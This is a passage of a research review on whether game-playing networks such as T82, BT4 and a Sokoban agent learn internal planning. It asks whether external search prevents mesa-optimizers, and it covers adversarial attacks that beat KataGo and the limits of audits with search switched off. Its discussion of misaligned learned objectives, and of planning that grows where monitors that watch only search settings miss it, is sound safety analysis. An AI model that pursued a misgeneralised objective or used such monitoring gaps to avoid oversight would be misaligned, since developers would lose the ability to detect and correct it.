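The agent carried out a plan that the researchers had written into it. Jenner and colleagues had no result of this kind for T82.

However, the levels were simple and handmade. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected the agent with their box probe in 49.3 percent of attempts on average. The figure was 82.5 percent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them. Interventions tended to fail when the push would have trapped the box, and if they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

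The same probe predicted at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. This is much further ahead than the fifth or seventh move in T82, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because *Sokoban* has no opponent and many of the 50 steps are spent walking to the next box.

When Bush and colleagues gave the agent five idle steps to think, the plan they decoded became steadily more accurate. They also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The versions that reliably benefited from extra thinking time were those from which the probes could already decode a plan well.

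### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out a large part of the algorithm. The DRC's three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of several. Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

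Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3 percent.

The paper illustrates the algorithm with a box that can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The network's first filters activate a few squares next to the box and next to the target, so the beginnings of both routes appear almost at once. Other filters, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then lengthen each piece by a few squares at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only where it cannot continue straight.

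Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The extension kernels spread these values too, so if a path runs into a dead end, the negative value travels back along it and erases the last few steps. Another route can then take over. The paper describes this as a form of backtracking.

When two routes both work, the network still has to choose one. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so a slightly stronger "down" channel soon silences the "right" channel. Removing the connections between these two channels kept both routes active.

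Four other networks trained from different starting parameters had the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between directions. The explanation was also useful for improving the original network. Multiplying the strength of its extension kernels by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

### Whether this is a search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the DRC does not search, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had not found a representation of each plan's value, and the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

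The 2025 paper shows that its network can hold two routes at once and discard one, which is better evidence of internal search than anyone has for T82 or BT4. It is less clear that the network chooses a route because the route is better. Every step reduces the reward, yet the numbers in the path channels do not fall as a path gets longer. The network usually chooses shorter routes because their two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

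The paper nevertheless calls the agent a mesa-optimizer and treats the path channels as its learned value function. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a mesa-optimizer to have an explicit objective. Targets add positive values to a path, obstacles add negative ones, and the stronger path wins, so these values rank the alternatives. But the ranking depends partly on which route connects first, which makes it a rather loose objective. I would say the agent meets the definition only on a generous reading.

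The result is partly consistent with the 2019 remark that chess without external search would plausibly require something like a tree search. The DRC learned a general procedure for working out new levels, as the reasoning behind that remark would suggest, but the procedure builds paths from both ends instead of branching out from the current position as a tree search does.

### Training BT4 further without search

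Miłosz and colleagues continued BT4's training with self-play in which the network chose every move in a single forward pass. Training rewarded a move according to how much it improved the value network's estimate:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v is the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player to move. The position before the move is s, and the position after it is s′. If v is 0.50 before the move and 0.35 for the opponent afterward, A is 0.15, and training makes the move more likely.

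This method can only reward moves that the network tries. As it favors one move, it tries the others less often, and it may settle on a single choice before finding the best one. Miłosz and colleagues therefore compared several penalties, called regularizers, that work against this. Their preferred one is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original BT4:

KL = Σ_a p_BT4(a) ln(p_BT4(a) / p(a))

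where p is the policy in training. The penalty is large if the new policy almost abandons a move that BT4 considered promising. For a move to which BT4 gave 30 percent, cutting the probability to 3 percent makes that move's term 0.69. The reverse KL swaps the two policies and makes it cheaper to drop moves. The more common entropy bonus encourages the network to spread its probability over all legal moves, good or bad.

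The table shows the versions that also played less randomly once the value network rated a game as decided. The second-to-last column gives the probability that the network produces the whole solution when it samples its moves from its policy, as a geometric mean over puzzles.

| Version | Mate-in-four accuracy | Chance of a full mate-in-five line | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 77.2% | 16.1% | |
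| No regularizer | 79.2% | 1.1% | +9.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 81.6% | 1.1% | −5.8 |
| Reverse KL | 81.3% | 12.6% | +16.2 |
| Forward KL | 81.4% | 16.9% | +11.7 |

The largest gain in the study, 16.6 Elo points, came from the version that used the forward KL without the adjustment for decided games. The Elo changes have error margins of about 8 points, and each version comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the best versions may be due to chance.

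Without a regularizer, the network's chance of producing a full mate-in-five line fell to 0.07 of its former value, but it became better at finding mates in four with its top move. It had lost alternative moves rather than look-ahead. From the starting position, it put 99.9 percent of its probability on one sequence of four moves. Such a network gives a solution a probability of nearly 100 percent when its top move is right and nearly zero when it is wrong, and a few values near zero sharply lower a geometric mean. On the hardest puzzles, the arithmetic mean of the chance of producing the solution doubled from 30 to 60 percent, while the geometric mean fell from 20 to 1 percent.

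The gains came mostly from reordering moves to which BT4 already gave a high probability. On a set of 100,000 puzzles, the original network picked a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and the version trained with the forward KL corrected 1,595 of them. It corrected about 41 percent of the errors where BT4 had given the solution a probability above 30 percent, and none of the 390 where that probability was below 5 percent.

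Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that it restores some of the winning moves that the last layers override, an effect that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found in T82. That would improve play without any new look-ahead. They did not examine the middle layers, so the accuracy gains could come from deeper look-ahead, better use of existing look-ahead, or better pattern recognition. Accuracy on puzzles doesn't settle the question either, since BT4 lost playing strength when trained on puzzle solutions alone.

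### What differs besides the search

| | T82 | *Sokoban* DRC | BT4 after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Chess | *Sokoban* | Chess |
| Memory between moves | No | Yes | No |
| Search in training | Yes | No | Only before the last 2,000 steps |
| Training signal | Visit counts and game results | Rewards from its own play | Changes in its own value estimates |
| Parameters | 109 million | About 1.3 million | 191 million |
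| Evidence of look-ahead | Interventions and probes | Interventions, probes and analysis of the weights | Behavior only |

Memory may matter as much as the absence of search. It gives the DRC more sequential layers of computation, and it makes long plans more useful because the network can follow the same plan for dozens of steps.

Bush and colleagues tested two variants of the DRC. One runs a single layer nine times per step. It solved 84.9 percent of unseen levels and gained only 0.8 percentage points on medium levels from five thinking steps. The other runs nine different layers once per step. It solved 94.2 percent and gained 5.3 points. In both networks, the researchers could read plans with probes and change them with interventions, so forming these plans does not require running the same layers repeatedly within a step. Both networks did still carry memory from one step to the next.

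A residual network with 24 blocks and no memory gives a better comparison with chess networks. Predictions of box movements read from its activations became more accurate up to about layer 10, and predictions of the agent's own movements up to about layer 16. Interventions again changed the agent's route. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the network had a working plan by layer 10 in only two of the four levels they show in detail. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that affects behavior in a residual network, though most of their other findings did not carry over to it. These results are some evidence against Byrnes's doubt that residual networks could contain a planner, and they suggest that memory helps planning but is not necessary for it.

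The game also matters. When Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on a simplified Pac-Man, the probes used for the agent's movement in *Sokoban* found little. Other probes could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps, but its plans were shorter and changed more than in *Sokoban*. Neither agent had external search, so the difference must have another cause. *Sokoban* is unusually suited to a grid-shaped network, because each push affects only neighboring squares and no opponent interferes.

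Training without search could either help or hinder learned look-ahead, because the training signals differ. A *Sokoban* agent loses reward whenever it fails to foresee a trapped box, so its training directly rewards planning. A policy network trained on visit counts from tree search gets a detailed target for every position, which may teach look-ahead more efficiently than an occasional reward.

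BT4's further training avoids the problems of memory and game, but the network had already learned from search. The value network that guided the new training had learned from games played with search, and the forward KL kept the policy close to what it had learned from visit counts. The new training also used only about two million positions (2,000 steps of 1,024 each), which may be too few for BT4's look-ahead to change much. In *Sokoban*, most of the benefit from thinking time developed over the first 70 million steps, though the games and networks are too different for an exact comparison.

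The *Sokoban* studies show that networks can learn extensive planning without external search, but not that the same networks would have learned less with a search attached. Their results also cannot be compared directly with the chess results, because a 57.6 percent drop in solved levels and a fall of 1.88 in the log-odds of a chess move are not on a common scale.

### The missing experiment

Neither these studies nor the earlier chess studies compare look-ahead in two versions of a network that share the same architecture and data but differ in external search. Such an experiment is feasible, but it has to test the teaching effect and the substitution effect separately.

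To test the teaching effect, researchers could collect a fixed set of chess positions from games that a network played without search, then compute several sets of targets for those positions. One set would value each legal move by a single evaluation of the position after it, another by a search of 20 visits below each move, and a third by a search of 200. The formula of Grill and colleagues can turn each set of values into target probabilities. If all the sets use the same value network, the targets differ only in their depth of look-ahead. Another group of networks would learn from the results of the same games, without search targets.

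Each group should contain several transformers of the same size with different starting parameters. Researchers would repeat the patching experiments of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that all the networks solve. They would also need to compare networks of equal playing strength, using versions saved at different points in training. Otherwise the networks with better targets might show more look-ahead just because they play better overall.

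Testing the substitution effect requires a loss that accounts for later search. During training, a 100-visit search guided by the current network could check each position. If the search finds the best move, the policy network would not be trained on that position. Control networks would skip the same number of similarly difficult positions, chosen regardless of what the search finds. If external search makes learned look-ahead redundant, networks trained only where the search misses the best move should develop less of it than the controls. Searching every training position takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to start with small networks.

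The weak reading concerns the combined effect of deep search targets and corrections limited to what search misses. To test it, researchers would train one more group with both and compare it with the group that learned from game results alone. Less look-ahead in the new group, at equal strength, would support the prediction.

A *Sokoban* version would be easier to run, because the DRC is small and researchers already know which channels represent its plan. One group of networks could learn from rewards and another from the results of a tree search on the same levels. In chess, the quickest step would be to repeat the patching experiments on BT4 before and after the training that Miłosz and colleagues gave it. This could show whether BT4's existing look-ahead gets stronger or weaker once it stops training on search targets, but not how much look-ahead it would have learned without them.

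## What the evidence means for systems that rely on external search

Hubinger and colleagues raised hand-written search with a learned objective as a possible safety measure against mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that are themselves optimizers. A network could start optimizing without its programmers intending it to, and take extreme actions outside its expected role. It could also pursue an objective that differs from the training objective. They give the example of an agent trained to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent may learn to seek red things, and in a maze with blue doors it would go just as efficiently to a red object instead of the door. If developers could keep mesa-optimizers from arising, they would not have to solve this problem.

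### A hand-written search with a learned objective

A reader of the 2019 forum post asked how the design helps if the danger comes from a misaligned objective, since the network still learns the objective. Hubinger replied that built-in search might prevent mesa-optimization, and that he was not arguing it would make the system more aligned. This does not resolve the reader's concern, because a hand-written route planner with a learned measure of success that rewards red things will lead the agent to red things as reliably as a learned planner would.

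Another participant gave a better reason, which is that the design gives programmers more control. Because they wrote the search, they know where the objective enters it, so they can train that component directly toward the goal they want or force it into a particular form. With a learned optimizer, they would first have to find which of its weights represent the objective. The participant conceded that the learned objective could still be badly wrong in situations unlike those in training.

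In AlphaZero, the value network serves as the objective, and programmers train it directly on what they want, the results of games. They can also read its estimate for any position, limit the number of simulations and inspect the tree. Chess and Go have a safeguard that few other tasks have, because the rules determine the true result wherever the search reaches the end of a game. Without such rules, a deeper search would only find options that the learned objective rates more highly.

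### Planning does not stay in the hand-written part

The look-ahead in T82 and BT4 shows that some planning happens inside the network, although systems that rely on external search are designed on the assumption that it happens in the code. Limiting the number of simulations has no effect on the planning inside the network. With MCTS switched off, T82 still looks several moves ahead and plays strong chess. The *Sokoban* networks learned to plan without ever having an external search.

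Training a network on search results probably teaches it to do more planning itself, although no experiment has measured this effect in chess. If the effect is real, a network could get better at planning over many rounds of training while the search settings stayed the same, and developers who monitored only those settings would not notice.

The consequences look modest so far. The design was supposed to prevent networks from developing objectives that compete with the one the programmers chose, and nobody has found such an objective in T82 or BT4. But these networks do show that built-in search cannot guarantee that none will develop.

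External search can also hide a network's faults. On the forgotten puzzles, a few hundred visits corrected nearly all of T82's errors, but experiments in Go show that search does not always correct a network's errors.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained networks called adversaries solely to beat it. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights.

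The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing and trained a second adversary. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo even when KataGo uses a great deal of search.

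| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None, policy network alone | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but search clearly helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues call search "a valid tool" for making a program more robust, but say it is not enough on its own.

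In the forgotten puzzles, search could rely on T82's value network to correct the policy network, but in the ring positions KataGo's value network is wrong too. It typically gives KataGo a better than 99 percent chance of winning for most of the game and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture.

A search that relies on such a value network mostly repeats the network's mistake. Suppose 99 percent of the evaluations below a move return 0.98, which corresponds to a 99 percent chance of winning, and 1 percent reach the capture and return −1. The average is still 0.96. Averaging cannot cancel these errors because they are all overestimates. The search recovers only if it finds the capture early enough to concentrate its visits there.

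The adversary's search method is further evidence that KataGo's search often fails to change the outcome. The adversary chooses its moves by predicting KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network alone, as if KataGo did not search. Although that assumption is false, the predictions were good enough for the adversary to win most games when KataGo searched millions of positions.

Other Go programs share the weakness, and a human player can exploit it. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, a Go program related to Leela Chess Zero, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

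### Defenses and additional search

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already started a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues attacked the resulting networks and ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. Each defended network resisted the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat it with variants of the same strategy.

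| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, a year of training on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, with more such positions | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds against an adversary | 59% | 42% |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rows can't be used to rank the defenses. Sixteen times as much search lowered the adversary's win rate by 17 to 38 percentage points, which is useful but does not come close to fixing the weakness. A human amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

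As a third defense, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. With 65,536 visits, the transformer version played at about the level of top humans, but an adversary still won 78 percent of the games. The convolutional architecture is therefore not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that only plays against itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. In that case, distilling the search makes the problem worse, because if the value network misjudges ring positions, the search will often choose the wrong moves and the policy network will learn to predict them.

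To judge whether search repairs a fault efficiently, Tseng and colleagues compared how quickly a network improved with more search against a copy of itself, whose search was fixed, and against an adversary. The network needed more additional search against the strongest adversaries than against the copy, although those adversaries play much worse Go.

Other attacks weakened quickly as search increased. One adversary won 81 percent of its games against the network from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The network is already superhuman in normal play at 512 visits. A developer who tested it only at 4,096 visits would see a rare problem and could easily miss how common it becomes when someone runs the program with fewer visits on a slower computer.

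In experiments with MuZero, Hamrick and colleagues similarly found that search made up for small differences from the training conditions when the model of the environment was good enough. Search alone did not produce strong generalization to new conditions.

### Three design choices

Developers who want to keep planning out of the network, or at least know how much it contains, have several options. The table shows how three of them would influence the substitution and teaching effects. These are predictions based on how the effects work, since nobody has tested the options for this purpose.

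| Choice | Substitution effect | Teaching effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never train on search results | Remains | Largely disappears | Weaker play, and networks can learn to plan from rewards |
| Limit the network's depth | Remains, with more of the work left to external search | Remains, but the network has less room to respond | Also limits pattern recognition |
| Audit the network with search off | No change | No change | Misses abilities that do not reach the output |

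Never distilling the search has precedents in control engineering. In model-predictive control, a program plans from the current situation, acts, and plans again, without training a policy on the results. Hamrick and colleagues note that such methods adapt quickly to new situations but may not be enough for games like Go, which need long-term reasoning. For example, their MuZero version with one-move-deep targets failed completely in *Sokoban*.

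Ending the policy network's training on visit counts may still leave some of the search's teaching effect in place. The program can still train its value network on the results of games that the search played, and predicting those results also rewards looking ahead. To remove the effect entirely, developers would have to generate the games without search as well, and the *Sokoban* networks show that even this would not reliably prevent planning.

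Limiting a network's depth restricts planning regardless of the training signal. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues offer a related conjecture, which they call speculative, that the shallowest circuit for solving a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Training does not find the shallowest circuit, so the conjecture guarantees nothing about real networks.

Researchers have since developed ways to measure the relevant depth in language models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how much reasoning a model can do in sequence without putting it into words. Their measure is roughly the length of the longest computational path that does not pass through something people can interpret. Developers can calculate it before training, from the architecture and the plans for training and use. Among models with public weights, it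 mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper urges developers to track and report it.

A network can learn much from distilling millions of searches, but distillation does not increase the number of sequential steps the network can perform in one pass. A depth limit therefore caps how much step-by-step calculation training can move from the search into the network. In chess the limit would have to be low to matter, since 15 layers already allow look-ahead to the fifth move and perhaps the seventh. The small transformers of Ruoss and colleagues solved far fewer puzzles with 2 or 4 layers than with 8, so a strict limit would probably make a network considerably weaker when it plays without search.

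External search looks better when judged by how much of the calculation people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* concludes that AI systems should have high serial depth overall but low opaque serial depth. AlphaZero comes close, because its search can run hundreds of passes one after another and stores readable board positions, values and visit counts between them. MuZero does worse because it carries hidden states from one node to the next, so the unreadable part of the calculation grows with every move down the tree. A hand-written search has this advantage whether or not it suppresses learned search.

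**Auditing with search off** doesn't change either effect, but it reveals part of how they have shaped the network. It would have exposed the puzzles T82 could no longer solve. It can also mislead in both directions. The adversary that made KataGo pass too early won nearly every game against the policy network alone. Against KataGo with just 8 visits, it won only 15 percent of games when it used the policy network to predict KataGo's moves. An auditor could therefore spend a lot of effort on a fault that rarely matters in use.

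A network that gives a wrong answer without search may still have computed the right one, as T82 did for many of the solutions it rejected. A thorough audit would examine the network's middle layers and test it at several levels of search, from none to more than it will have in use. An audit of KataGo would also need newly trained adversaries, because ordinary opponents had not exposed the ring weakness in years of public use.

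### Language models that search in text

Researchers have also used board games to test a model deliberately trained to do the search itself. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess and three other games. Given a position, the model writes out legal moves and a predicted chance of winning for each. It learned these predictions from game engines such as Stockfish. It also writes the position that follows a move, so a search can use the model instead of separate code for the game's rules.

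In the external version, MCTS calls the model for every position it adds to the tree. The chess rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings come from games against Stockfish at various strengths. They use a blitz chess scale, although the search would be too slow for blitz. As in MuZero, the tree depends on a learned model of the game, but here each node contains a position written as text, which a person can check. The model updated the board correctly in nearly every puzzle position and in 99.6 percent of randomly generated positions unlike any in normal play.

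For the other version, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on a mixture of its original data and minimax search trees up to three moves deep, written out as text. Afterward the model could write such a tree itself and then choose a move, without an outside program controlling it. In a test on 5,980 positions, 99.6 percent of its trees had the requested shape. It played better with larger trees. In one position, it initially ranked a queen move to d6 highest, but the tree it then wrote showed that a capture on g6 was the only winning move.

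Schultz and colleagues call this internal search, but the model carries it out over many forward passes with access to its earlier output, so the result does not show that a single pass can contain a tree search. It is still direct evidence that training can transfer a search procedure from hand-written code to a network. The chess experiments on visit counts could not establish this because Leela's policy network was trained only on the final counts, whereas this model was trained on the steps of the search.

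By the 2019 definition, the resulting model is arguably a mesa-optimizer, because it compares lines of play by their predicted chance of winning. But the developers intended this, and the candidate lines and their scores appear in the text, so it lacks the features that made unintended optimization worrying. The network still evaluates individual positions internally, and errors like KataGo's could occur there.

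The method needs a strong engine to label positions. Schultz and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to design a good value function for general conversation. That is also the main obstacle to using the 2019 design outside games, because a hand-written search over possible replies needs a way to rank them.

### Search in the training of reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write a chain of thought before they answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares a common way of training them with the training of AlphaZero and Leela. In a reasoning model, each node of the search tree is a piece of text instead of a chess position, and each possible continuation is a branch. The model samples several complete chains for each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the text in successful chains more likely and the text in failed ones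 less likely. Both methods distill the results of a search into the network that guided it.

With both tree search and sampled chains of reasoning, the network can learn only what its current preferences allow the search to find. The limit is much stricter for sampled chains. If a model has a 10 percent chance of producing a correct chain, 16 samples will include at least one about 81 percent of the time, but if the chance is 0.1 percent, that falls to 1.6 percent. When every chain fails, they all receive the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on language models may have taken so long to work because it needed models that already succeeded occasionally.

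In the forgotten puzzles, MCTS overcame a mistaken preference by deliberately trying neglected moves and returning to those that turned out well. Sampled chains have no such mechanism, so they are worse at overcoming mistaken preferences. Sandmann and colleagues therefore expect that training would rarely correct a preference like T82's for safe moves in a reasoning model, because the model would seldom succeed during training on the problems where that preference does harm.

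The comparison has limits. A model can try an approach, abandon it and try another within a single chain of thought, much as the model of Schultz and colleagues explores several moves in one text. This backtracking could correct some mistaken preferences without external search. The evidence for the override also comes from causal experiments on one chess network with an unusual type of transformer layer, and Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens in mathematical reasoning. Researchers could test this by looking for problems on which a model's middle layers favor the right next step but its sampled chains almost never take it, and then checking whether the chains take that step after further training.
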